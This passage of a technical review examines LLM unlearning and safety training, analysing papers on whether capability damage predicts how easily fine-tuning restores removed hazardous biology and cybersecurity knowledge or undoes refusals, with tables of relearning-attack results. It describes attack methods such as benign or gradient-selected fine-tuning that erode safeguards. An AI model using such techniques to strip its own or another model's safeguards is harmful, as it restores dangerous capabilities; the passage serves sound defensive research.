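Spearman's correlation compares the two sets of ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 86 at 1B and 80 at 3B, so ρ is about −0.54 and −0.43. Methods that caused more damage tended to show less regain, contrary to the between-method hypothesis.

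This is weak evidence. With seven points, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Four of the 1B models also lost nearly the same amount of utility, between 0.098 and 0.110, so small measurement errors could reorder them. The result depends heavily on RMU, which did the least damage and regained the most at both sizes. Without RMU, the correlations weaken to −0.26 and −0.09.

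Measuring regain in absolute terms, rather than as a fraction of the amount removed, makes little difference here. Using the fraction would leave the order of the methods unchanged at 1B. At 3B it would put GradDiff above RMU, but the correlation would stay negative.

### What the averages hide

No gradient-ascent model at 1B had a utility anywhere near the average. The model that unlearned two authors was almost undamaged, while the other two were wrecked. Separating the runs by the number of forgotten authors gives a very different picture. These are the 1B results for fine-tuning on retained authors only:

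| Method | Authors forgotten | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | Extraction strength after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 0.594 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.276 |
| Gradient ascent | 20 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.392 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 0.587 | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| GradDiff | 10 | 0.467 | 0.108 | 0.258 |
| GradDiff | 20 | 0.442 | 0.082 | 0.271 |
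| NPO | 2 | 0.595 | 0.181 | 0.148 |
| NPO | 10 | 0.464 | 0.101 | 0.212 |
| NPO | 20 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.285 |

Within each method, the more damaged model not only regained more but also ended up with more of the forgotten content. Across the nine models, Spearman's correlation between damage and regain is +0.98. For the corresponding nine models at 3B it is +0.85. (These figures, too, are a new calculation from the results that Chen and colleagues published.)

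In the most damaged gradient-ascent model, one pass of fine-tuning on the retained authors raised utility from zero to 0.596, which is full recovery. Much of the forgotten content also returned, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned it. This may be because gradient ascent had broken something that answers about all the authors depend on, and fine-tuning repaired it.

The number of forgotten authors could explain both trends, since a larger forget set means more unlearning steps. NPO at 3B provides a rough control, because utility stayed between 0.655 and 0.674 however many authors the model unlearned. Regain also stayed between 0.019 and 0.031, so a larger forget set did not by itself make the content easier to recover with harmless data.

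The pattern has two limits. When the attacker trained on the forgotten authors as well as the retained ones, regain for those undamaged NPO models rose from 0.068 to 0.189 to 0.339. RMU does not fit the pattern even with harmless data. At 1B, its three models regained between 0.235 and 0.404 with little loss of utility, and adding them to the nine lowers the correlation from +0.98 to +0.58.

With pruning, by contrast, greater loss of utility accompanied less recovery of the forgotten content. As Chen and colleagues raised the share of weights that FRP removed from 0.5% to 10%, utility fell from 0.544 to 0.143, and extraction strength after fine-tuning fell from 0.219 to 0.064. They argue that fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so weights that respond mainly to forgotten content hardly change while the model trains on other things. They conclude that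 the choice of weights matters more than how far the weights move, and propose a score called FRAG to measure it.

Under heavy pruning, though, some of this durability is just damage to the model. The most heavily pruned model scored 0.038 before fine-tuning, lower than the 0.060 scored by a model that was never trained on the authors.

### Comparisons at equal damage

Unlearning methods that do about equal damage can differ in how easily they are reversed, which is evidence that damage is not what makes unlearning fragile. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of RMU and FRP and compared 1B models with nearly the same utility. The RMU models regained 1.9 to 4.9 times as much of what they had unlearned as the FRP models did.

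Sondej and colleagues ran a broader comparison of this kind on three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. They tested unlearning on five datasets, which covered hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about real people, harmful answers about animals, and sycophancy (here meaning flattering users and endorsing their views). They compared RepSelect with GradDiff, NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a version of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model) and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an altered version of its own predictions. Every method had the same KL budget of 0.01 and the same number of tuning trials.

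In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect left the forbidden answers least likely after fine-tuning. It lowered their probability, relative to the original model after the same fine-tuning, 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method did.

On hazardous biology, the competing methods unlearned almost nothing within the budget, so fine-tuning had little to reverse. On harmful tendencies, some of them suppressed the behaviour at least as well as RepSelect did. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO lowered the average probability of each word in harmful answers about animals to 12.4%, slightly below RepSelect's 12.8%. On Qwen3.5-9B, RMU lowered it from 12.8% to 3.4%, while RepSelect lowered it to 9.0%. Fine-tuning then reversed almost all of the competitors' progress. RepSelect kept a modest advantage, with each word about 13% less likely than in the fine-tuned original model.

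RMU's result on Qwen counts particularly against using damage as a warning. At the same measured damage, RMU did better than RepSelect before the attack and worse after it. A broader measure of damage might have separated them, since the budget covers only Wikipedia text and the models could have differed in how well they still handled conversation.

### Durable unlearning with little visible damage

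Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report results that do fit the hypothesis. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea" and to reproduce its original predictions on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and, unlike KL divergence, has an upper limit.

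The reason for this choice is the size of the first updates. If the model gives probability q to the next word of the refusal, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is

$$2(1-q) \;\text{ for KL}, \qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \;\text{ for Jensen–Shannon}$$

At q = 0.001 these are about 2 and 0.007. The retain term has no gradient at the start, because the model has not changed yet, so nothing offsets KL's large gradient. Singh and colleagues found that this damaged the model early in training and that it did not recover. With Jensen–Shannon, the gradients of the two terms grow together.

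The unlearning methods were tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 questions about minor historical topics such as the Cod Wars. The forget score is strict, because a fact counts as remembered if the model correctly answers any of several rewordings of the question. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, so 0.50 means equal quality.

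| Model | Win rate | MMLU | Retained facts | Forgotten facts after unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on retained facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.50 | 59.6% | 60.1% | 76% | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 57.5% | 46.8% | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL version | 0.36 | 58.1% | 51.3% | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 0.37 | 49.6% | 59.1% | 12% | 14% | 24% |
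| JensUn | 0.48 | 57.7% | 56.0% | 0% | 3% | 23% |

The two models with the most damage on win rate or accuracy on retained facts regained by far the most. RMU had easily the most damage on MMLU but regained the least. The rank correlation between damage and regain on unrelated data is +1.0 using retained facts, +0.8 using win rate and −0.4 using MMLU. Four models are too few to establish any of these correlations, but the results show how much the answer can depend on which test measures the damage. RMU regained the least here but ranked last for durability in the TOFU averages, so durability doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a method.

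Doubling JensUn's training to 400 steps lowered the score after fine-tuning on retained facts from 23% to 3%, with no loss in win rate. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that later updates are fragile. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the forgotten answers for two of the five topics. Accuracy on the other three topics was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. JensUn is a good example of durable unlearning without much damage, though so far the evidence comes from its inventors and one small set of facts.

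Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found the reverse combination, with strong resistance to recovery but heavy capability damage. PALU, which makes a model uncertain about the first words of a forbidden answer, resisted recovery best of six methods tested on general facts in Llama-3.1-8B. At most 13% of the forgotten answers came back, compared with 76% for RMU. But PALU kept only 49.9% of the original model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems, while RMU kept 99.2%.

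That looks like a trade-off for durability, but the recovery tests did not include fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues sampled varied answers instead of always taking the most likely word, repeated key words from the question, and rounded the weights to lower precision. These tests detect knowledge that can be recovered without further training, so a model could pass them and still relearn quickly. PALU's advantage also didn't hold for every model. On Qwen3-14B, the same three tests recovered between 41% and 62% of the answers.

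### The ranking changes with the fine-tuning data

NPO damaged free-form answers more than RMU did. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, NPO was also more durable than RMU when the fine-tuning data was hazardous biology text from the forget set, but less durable when the data came from unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. For this pair, whether the more damaging method was also the more durable one depended on the fine-tuning data.

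Across the seven 3B models tested by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between damage and regain is +0.32 when the attacker trains only on retained authors, and −0.32 when it also trains on the forgotten ones. With so few models, neither correlation is strong evidence on its own, but the change is in the same direction as in the comparison of NPO and RMU.

A plausible reason is that harmless data can restore forbidden knowledge only indirectly, by repairing what that knowledge shares with other abilities, and a more damaged model has more to repair. Data from the forget set can reactivate or reteach the knowledge directly, whether or not other abilities are damaged.

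RMU is especially sensitive to the attack. After the 3B model unlearned 20 authors, its extraction strength was 0.034. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.058 with the retained authors, 0.075 with the forgotten authors, and 0.810 with both. NPO reached only 0.396 with both. Training length may explain part of the difference between using both groups and using only the forgotten authors, since a pass over the forgotten authors alone takes only about 50 steps.

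The ranking also depends on the learning rate. In another set of runs at 1B, RMU looked more durable than FRP at a learning rate of 0.000005, scoring 0.047 to FRP's 0.095. When Chen and colleagues doubled the rate, RMU scored 0.461 and FRP 0.120. After ten passes over all the authors, RMU reached 0.999, NPO 0.820 and FRP 0.752. Some of this was new learning, because a model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.365. Still, the methods seem to differ more in how quickly the content returns than in whether it does.

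The format of harmless data can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that, with equal numbers of training steps, meaningless placeholder Latin revived Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. Previous work had concluded that data on the same topic revived the most knowledge, but the paper points out that this work gave different datasets different amounts of training.

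The main experiments in that study test whether a model can give the full names of TOFU authors it has unlearned. The answers follow a template, roughly "The full name of the author is" followed by the name. Unlearning raised the loss more on the template than on the name. Fine-tuning on questions about *other* authors' names restored the template, and the forgotten names came back with it.

This suggests that damage and reversal share a cause, because the model also needs the template to answer questions about the authors it should remember. As a remedy, the researchers tested rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. With gradient ascent, 50 unlearning steps were then enough to keep the forgotten names hidden throughout fine-tuning. The average score on retained authors rose from 0.161 to 0.313, partly because unlearning needed fewer steps. So one change to the forget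 set reduced both the damage and the reversal.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also compares gradient ascent and NPO with two methods that teach refusal. One trains the model to answer "I don't know", and the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to prefer a refusal to the real answer. Both hid the names sooner than gradient ascent and NPO did. But fine-tuning on similarly worded questions then brought back nearly all the names within a few steps, while it consistently brought back fewer in models trained with gradient ascent or NPO.

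Fan and colleagues found that DPO, which trains the model to refuse, left free-form abilities close to those of the original model. Yet DPO was generally easier to reverse with the biology text than GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, which had damaged those abilities more. A method that does less damage can therefore be easier to undo, at least with harmful data. JensUn also uses a refusal target, but it isn't fragile. All three studies used refusals to hide particular knowledge, so their results do not show how damage relates to reversal in a chat model trained to decline harmful requests.

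### How collapsed models can look durable

Extreme damage can protect a model against a short attack. For example, when Chen and colleagues pruned 3% of the weights in a 1B model's feed-forward layers, choosing them by size alone, utility fell to zero. Extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after fine-tuning, which would count as perfect durability if one looked only at regain.

The same thing happened on a larger model, Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions to the level of guessing, and later fine-tuning on harmless data raised it by about one point at most. MMLU accuracy also fell to the level of guessing and stayed there. The model unlearned with RMU kept an MMLU accuracy of 57%, and fine-tuning restored 15 points on the hazardous questions. Including the three broken models in a correlation would make capability damage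 appear to protect unlearning from being undone.

Collapse doesn't always have this effect. On TOFU, the gradient-ascent models recovered from zero utility in a single pass. The effect may depend on how far the weights had moved. Gradient ascent moved them more than five times as far as RMU did on Zephyr, but only about as far as RMU did on TOFU.

A model can also score well on regain because it never unlearned anything. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which lowered its MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 74.0% but its accuracy on the hazardous questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning then lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 53.5%, so the noise was more durable than FRP as measured by regain.

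Excluding broken models is sensible, but deciding which ones are broken takes judgment. The same paper excludes a GradDiff version of Qwen2.5-14B as degenerate, although its MMLU accuracy was higher than FRP's (72.6% versus 66.8%). The GradDiff model's accuracy on the hazardous questions was at chance and rose by only three points after fine-tuning, so including it would have weakened the case for FRP.

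Measuring general ability again after the attack helps interpret the result. If general ability returns and the forbidden knowledge doesn't, the attack was strong enough to repair the model but did not undo the unlearning. If both return, as with gradient ascent on TOFU, the unlearning probably did little more than damage the model. If neither returns, as on Zephyr, the attack was too weak to show whether the knowledge is gone.

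## Evidence from inside the model: updates to shared representations

Comparing finished models can show whether damage and reversal occur together, but not why. Sondej and Yang traced both to changes in shared representations, which are activation patterns for concepts such as "virus" or "capital city" that the model uses for both hazardous and harmless material. Unlearning breaks these patterns, and later training on related text repairs them, because the model needs them to predict that text.

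The 2026 RepSelect paper took measurements based on this account. If the account is right, a developer could find the weakness before any attack by checking whether unlearning changes the same directions in the weights as fine-tuning does.

### Paris and Madrid

In its progress report, the group found that unlearning a fact about one capital city weakens facts about others, using Paris and Rome as the example. In the CIR paper, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens the Paris fact.

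The figure comes from comparing weight updates. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in its feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs. These multiply a vector of activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get an output $z = Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to $z$, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each output. For a single token (a word or part of one), the gradient for the weights is then

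$$G = g\,a^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = g_i a_j$$

and over a whole text these products add up. The similarity between the gradients of two facts is also a product:

$$\cos(G, G') = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a')$$

So two facts interfere only if both their activations and their output gradients point in similar directions. A similarity of 0.84 could be the product of 0.95 for the activations and 0.88 for the output gradients. Just before the answer, the activations for France and Spain are nearly identical, presumably because they mostly encode that the name of a capital comes next.

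"84% as strongly" is a slight simplification, because the cosine equals the ratio of the two effects only when both gradients have the same length. Sondej and colleagues explain in the later paper that they computed the cosine from a single pass through a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, without running any unlearning. It predicts the effect of a first small step, and the effect of a full run could be different.

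The Paris fact had a similarity of only about 50% in German or Spanish, and very little in Russian or Portuguese. Changing the fact but keeping the wording therefore left more overlap than rewording the same fact, which fits the rival explanation that unlearning mostly disrupts sentence structure. Structure can't fully explain the results, though, because Sondej and Yang saw no such disruption of false statements.

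### How CIR and RepSelect filter an update

MUDMAN's masking is crude because it works weight by weight, while the product form means the damage comes in whole rows and columns. One large activation $a_j$, for example, affects every weight in column $j$. Sondej and Yang used the Rome fact to find the harmful rows and columns, then blocked them. This cut the disruption of the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the intended effect, which they measured on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

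Blocking rows and columns is still too coarse, because a single activation takes part in many representations. CIR therefore removes directions instead, which it finds by principal component analysis. Suppose one records the activations for many tokens as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. To remove a component $v$ of length 1 from an activation vector, one subtracts the part that lies along it:

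$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

CIR removes the average and the top 24 components from the activations, and the average and the top 36 components from the output gradients, then multiplies what is left to get the update. It treats whatever is common across the texts as irrelevant to the target, so nobody has to specify which directions are harmless. It worked best when Sondej and Yang computed the components on the forget set. The number of components removed hardly mattered between 12 and 48, but removing the first few activation components was essential.

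After fine-tuning, CIR's reduction in accuracy on hazardous questions was over 30 times that of circuit breakers, the best alternative tested. The ratio is large mainly because almost none of the circuit breakers' effect survived. Accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches the level of random guessing, so the circuit breakers' remaining reduction could be little more than one point.

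RepSelect sums the gradient over the whole forget set and splits it by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple products, each with a singular value that gives its strength. It then shrinks the strong products. If the singular values are 10, 3, 1 and 1, RepSelect divides each one twice by its size relative to the smallest, once for the activations and once for the output gradients. This leaves 0.1, 0.33, 1 and 1, so the strongest direction in the original gradient becomes the weakest in the update. By default, RepSelect shrinks the top 512 directions.

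Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that takes the directions from the *retain* set's gradient and divides by the squares of the singular values. This approximates the update that unlearns the most for a given effect on retain text. In their tests, it left the least knowledge after the attack, or close to the least, for every model and dataset. So a rule based purely on limiting damage also made unlearning durable, as one would expect if damage and fragility share a cause. But a less damaging rule also allows more unlearning within the same damage limit, which could explain much of the gain.

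### Where the changes land

To test the account more directly, Sondej and colleagues took the principal components of activations on the biology forget set, in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then measured how much of various other things lay along the top 50:

| Quantity | Share in the top 50 components |
| --- | --- |
| Variance of activations on retain text | 36.4% |
| Weight update from fine-tuning on hazardous facts | 34% |
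| Weight updates from four older unlearning methods | 33–41% |
| Weight update from RepSelect | about 6% |

In Qwen3.5-9B the contrast was sharper, with 50–62% for fine-tuning and the older methods and about 4% for RepSelect.

The shares for weight updates count only the components that the researchers analysed, which seem to be the top 400 of several thousand. An update spread evenly across those 400 would have 12.5% of its measured size in the top 50. The fine-tuning update has 34% there, so it is clearly concentrated in the top 50, but the other 66% lies outside them. The retain figure also appears to be a share of those 400, because the paper's appendix gives the top 100 components only 14.4% of all retain variance. The top 50 would then hold roughly a tenth of all retain variance, which is still a lot for so few components.

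RepSelect's 6% shows that the method does what its inventors intended, but it isn't separate evidence that avoiding these directions makes unlearning durable. The inventors ran a better test of that by confining the unlearning update to one band of components at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally removed more of the knowledge, and the attack then restored less of it.

Some of the evidence fits this account less well. Sondej and colleagues describe the top components as "not forget-specific at all", but the forget set varies 4.3 times as much as the retain set along the top ten, and only 1.4 times as much along the lowest hundred analysed. So the top components are the ones that most distinguish the forget set from harmless biology. When the researchers translated the top components into words, they got terms like "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", while one of the lower components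 responded to sentences about a particular strain of rotavirus. The top components seem to encode the topic, and individual facts depend more on the lower ones.

Damage and reversal depend on different kinds of sharing, so damage may not always predict how easily unlearning is reversed. Unlearning does damage when it changes directions that matter for harmless text, and it is easy to reverse when it changes directions that the tested facts share with the attacker's training data. In hazardous biology, the top components fit both descriptions. But some directions might be common to all the harmful examples and rare in ordinary text, and unlearning along those would be easy to reverse while doing almost no damage.

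The one exception in the band experiment looks like a case of this. For harmful answers about animals in Qwen3.5-9B, the high-variance bands removed more of the behaviour at first, and fine-tuning then restored more of it. The older methods showed the same pattern on harmful tendencies while staying within the damage budget. So even if the shared-representation account is correct, low damage is a poor predictor of how easily safety training is undone for behaviour of this kind.

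### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Sondej and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for RepSelect's durability, as Proposition 1 of their paper. Let the forget-set gradient $G$ for one layer have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$. Suppose that the unlearning update has no part in the top $k$ directions, and that a later fine-tuning update is proportional to $G$. Then the share of the fine-tuning update (by squared size) that overlaps with the directions open to unlearning is

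$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^2}$$

With singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 100, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 111. If unlearning avoids only the first direction, the overlap is 11/111, or 9.9%. If it avoids the first two, the overlap is 2/111, or 1.8%.

Even a small share can be enough to undo the unlearning completely. In the second case, suppose unlearning moved the weights by α along each of the last two directions. A fine-tuning update of −αG would cancel both changes, but would also move the weights by 10α and 3α along the first two. That update is about 7.4 times as long as the unlearning update (the square root of 111/2). The proposition therefore shows that reversal takes a much larger update, which an attacker may still achieve with more training.

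The assumption that the fine-tuning update is proportional to the forget gradient is also doubtful, because the attacker trains on different facts and the gradient changes during training. If the update were as concentrated as in the example, nearly all of it would fall in the top few directions. The researchers found 34% of it in the top 50, or 32% when they took the directions from the weight gradient, as RepSelect does. The update could still be proportional if the true gradient is less concentrated than in the example, but that would weaken the guarantee. The researchers did not measure the share in all 512 directions that RepSelect shrinks.

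The paper extends the argument to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that can change each weight matrix only along a few directions. It concludes that a LoRA attack with fewer than $k$ directions has no overlap with the unlearning, provided those directions fall within the top $k$ components. This condition mostly did not hold in the paper's own measurements on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, where a LoRA adapter put only 13–16% of its measured update in the top 50 components.

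An experiment is more informative than the theorem here. Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who removes the top 512 directions from each fine-tuning step, and so trains only the part of the weights where RepSelect made most of its changes. At the best of three step sizes, this attack raised the average probability of the correct biology answer from 2.0% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

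If recovery meant undoing RepSelect's changes, the targeted attack should have done at least as well. Most of the recovery probably came through the common directions, which RepSelect had barely changed, so the attacker was finding another way to get the answer. Proposition 1 doesn't cover that possibility, because it only concerns whether two changes to one layer overlap. The experiments are better evidence than Proposition 1 that RepSelect's unlearning lasts.

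### Minor components and what CIR leaves behind

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked how activations changed during unlearning and the fine-tuning attack. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant (high-variance) components. Fine-tuning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes in the minor components were much more likely to last. The pattern held for several unlearning methods, including CIR.

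They explain it with a simplified model in which the fraction recovered along component $k$ after $T$ steps of fine-tuning is

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. Take components with variances of 100, 9 and 1. An attack just long enough to recover 90% along the first recovers about 19% along the second and 2% along the third. An attack ten times as long recovers practically all of the first, 87% of the second and 21% of the third.

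Unlike Proposition 1, this model accounts for the length of the attack, and it treats durability as a matter of how quickly the attack undoes safety training. Xiao and colleagues add a reason that a longer attack might not help. Minor components encode details of particular examples, so training on other examples gives no consistent signal for restoring them.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the top components from a layer's activations before computing the unlearning loss. A developer can use MCU and CIR together, because MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the weight update. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous cybersecurity questions. The base method is the loss that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, which pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original values. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to make unlearning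 withstand small changes to the weights in any direction.

| Method | WikiText loss (original = 1) | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.000 | 57.6% | – |
| Base method | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Base + MCU | 1.105 | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Base + CIR | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Base + CIR + MCU | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Base + CIR + SAM | 1.005 | 26.2% | 28.5% |

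The first four methods fit the hypothesis that damage predicts reversal, since the two that did heavy damage lost nearly all of their unlearning. But CIR alone regained 17.0 points of accuracy and CIR with MCU regained only 5.7, although both did the same measured damage. Some of that gap arises because CIR alone started from a lower accuracy, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions that had unlearned equally well. CIR alone still regained more, rising from 23.6% to 38.9%, while CIR with MCU rose from 23.9% to 32.6%.

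In that comparison, the WikiText loss of the CIR model was only 0.01% above its starting value, a tenth of the rise that Sondej and Yang treat as the start of damage. Fine-tuning still restored 45% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed on cybersecurity questions, and 16% on biology questions. The cybersecurity result is hard to reconcile with the fifty CIR runs, in which unlearning without damage seemed to last. The comparison with those runs isn't exact, because they measured damage on the retain set, and the test here had only about 40 questions. Still, the result comes from the same model and set of questions, and it weakens the main evidence for the within-run hypothesis.

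Xiao and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant components. Removing the top 32 from the loss gave 31.6% accuracy after the attack, while removing the next 32 gave 36.9% and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, all with the same WikiText loss. This supports the idea that durability depends on which components change. However, SAM beat MCU on these questions without selecting any components, which is a reason for caution. On biology, MCU did better, with 26.4% against SAM's 31.4%.

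They also used an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The attack raised accuracy from 19.1% to 35.8% for CIR alone, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% for CIR with MCU. They conclude that CIR leaves recoverable traces in the dominant components. The attack requires the original model, and anyone who has that model has no need to repair the unlearned one, so the test is more useful as a diagnosis than as a realistic threat. The traces probably remain because CIR filters the activations entering a layer and the gradients at its output, and neither filter stops the layer's output from changing along its dominant components.

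### Does the account reach refusal training?

Refusal training adds a behaviour on top of the hazardous knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place, so later fine-tuning has no damaged knowledge to repair. An account based on shared representations would therefore need a different form for refusals. If refusals depend on directions in the weights that many other abilities also depend on, almost any further training could disturb them, and installing them along those directions would probably harm the other abilities.

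Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety depends on a small number of very sensitive directions. Their tool is the Fisher information matrix $F$, which records how sharply the model's probabilities for a set of answers change as the weights move. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is roughly

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

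They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even though an update for an unrelated task should almost entirely miss those few directions in a model with billions of weights.

They propose that the path of fine-tuning bends. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by

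$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Even if the gradient $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ can have one. Movement into those directions then grows as $t^2$ and the loss of safe behaviour as $t^4$, so doubling the length of training multiplies the loss by 16. If $g$ has a component in the sensitive directions from the start, doubling the length of training multiplies the loss by only 4, but the loss begins earlier.

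Their experiments don't test the bending itself. They fine-tuned two small models, measured how far the total change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions, and compared this with the harmfulness of the answers, which another model graded from 1 to 5. These are some of the harmfulness scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
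| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 instructions chosen by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, overlap was high for the bad advice and the openly harmful data and substantially lower for most of the harmless data. However, it was not high for the 100 instructions chosen by their gradients, which look harmless but made Llama about as harmful as the medical advice did. The maths problems were another exception, as they had low overlap but raised Qwen's score to 3.42. With LoRA the relationship was unclear. The overlap score also grows with the square of the weight change, so it may partly measure how far the weights moved rather than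 where.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) examines whether safety has its own directions in a model's weights. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it and took the strongest directions of the difference. If those directions were specific to safety, fine-tuning on harmful answers should change the weights along them more than fine-tuning on maths does.

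Both kinds of fine-tuning put about the same share of their update in these directions as in random ones. But when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update in the strongest directions, it preserved more of both the gain in maths and the increase in harmfulness than an equally large part in random directions did. These directions seem to have a large effect on whatever the model is learning.

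They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and maths ability fell faster. In models trained only to be safe, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one. The results were the same when the safety training used only DPO, the preference-learning method.

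Springer and colleagues place safety in a small subspace, while Ponkshe and colleagues find no subspace specific to safety. Both can be right if refusals depend on a few directions that also matter for other things. Springer and colleagues computed the sensitive directions only for safe answers, so they can't tell whether the same directions are just as sensitive for maths or ordinary conversation. However, earlier pruning experiments that they cite suggest that safety depends at least partly on separate weights, because removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safe behaviour while general ability survived. Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear directions, so they might have missed a small set of individual weights.

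The overlap between safety and general learning fits the unlearning account, but the role of harmless data fits it less well. Unrelated Wikipedia text restored nothing to the biology models unlearned with NPO, but 100 maths problems were enough to make Qwen much more harmful. Disturbing a sensitive behaviour can explain the Qwen result, but repairing shared knowledge can't. The two accounts also differ on whether the damage can be predicted before fine-tuning. Under the unlearning account, the directions of unlearning and fine-tuning can be compared in advance. If the path bends as Springer and colleagues propose, a comparison at the start would be falsely reassuring. A bending path would also be a problem for defences like the one in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which identifies safety directions once, before fine-tuning, and keeps them fixed.

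Neither paper measured how much the original safety training reduced general ability, so neither can show that refusals are easier to undo when training them did more damage. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that could help test this. It removes from each safety update the part that lies along gradients for general abilities, much as CIR does for unlearning. If the shared-representation account holds for refusals, training them this way should do less damage to general ability and also make them harder to undo by fine-tuning.

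There is some reason to doubt that they would. A fact about one virus strain can depend on directions that matter for little else, but a refusal has to work for requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, so it probably needs shared directions. RepSelect's results on harmful tendencies, which are also general behaviours, were much weaker than its results on facts. Refusals may also be fragile because safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply, a cause unrelated to shared directions.

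## Experiments that change how a model stores what is to be removed

Most unlearning experiments so far started from models that had learnt hazardous and harmless material together, so nobody could control how much the two overlapped inside the model. If this overlap both causes the off-target damage and makes unlearning easy to reverse, then unlearning should do less damage and be harder to reverse in a model that stores the two separately. The prediction about damage has now been tested directly, but the evidence on reversal comes from experiments that also changed other things.

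### Six models with different degrees of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. They varied how separate biology was from other knowledge in each model, and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

To do this they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small part of the network for one subject. In each layer, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads (components that move information between words) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. What happened in a training step then depended on the text:

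- On biology articles, about 3.7% of the data, they blocked all updates to weights outside the reserved part.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network had to learn to do without it.
- On the remaining articles, they trained the whole network as usual.

They trained six models with increasing separation by applying these rules only in the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps.

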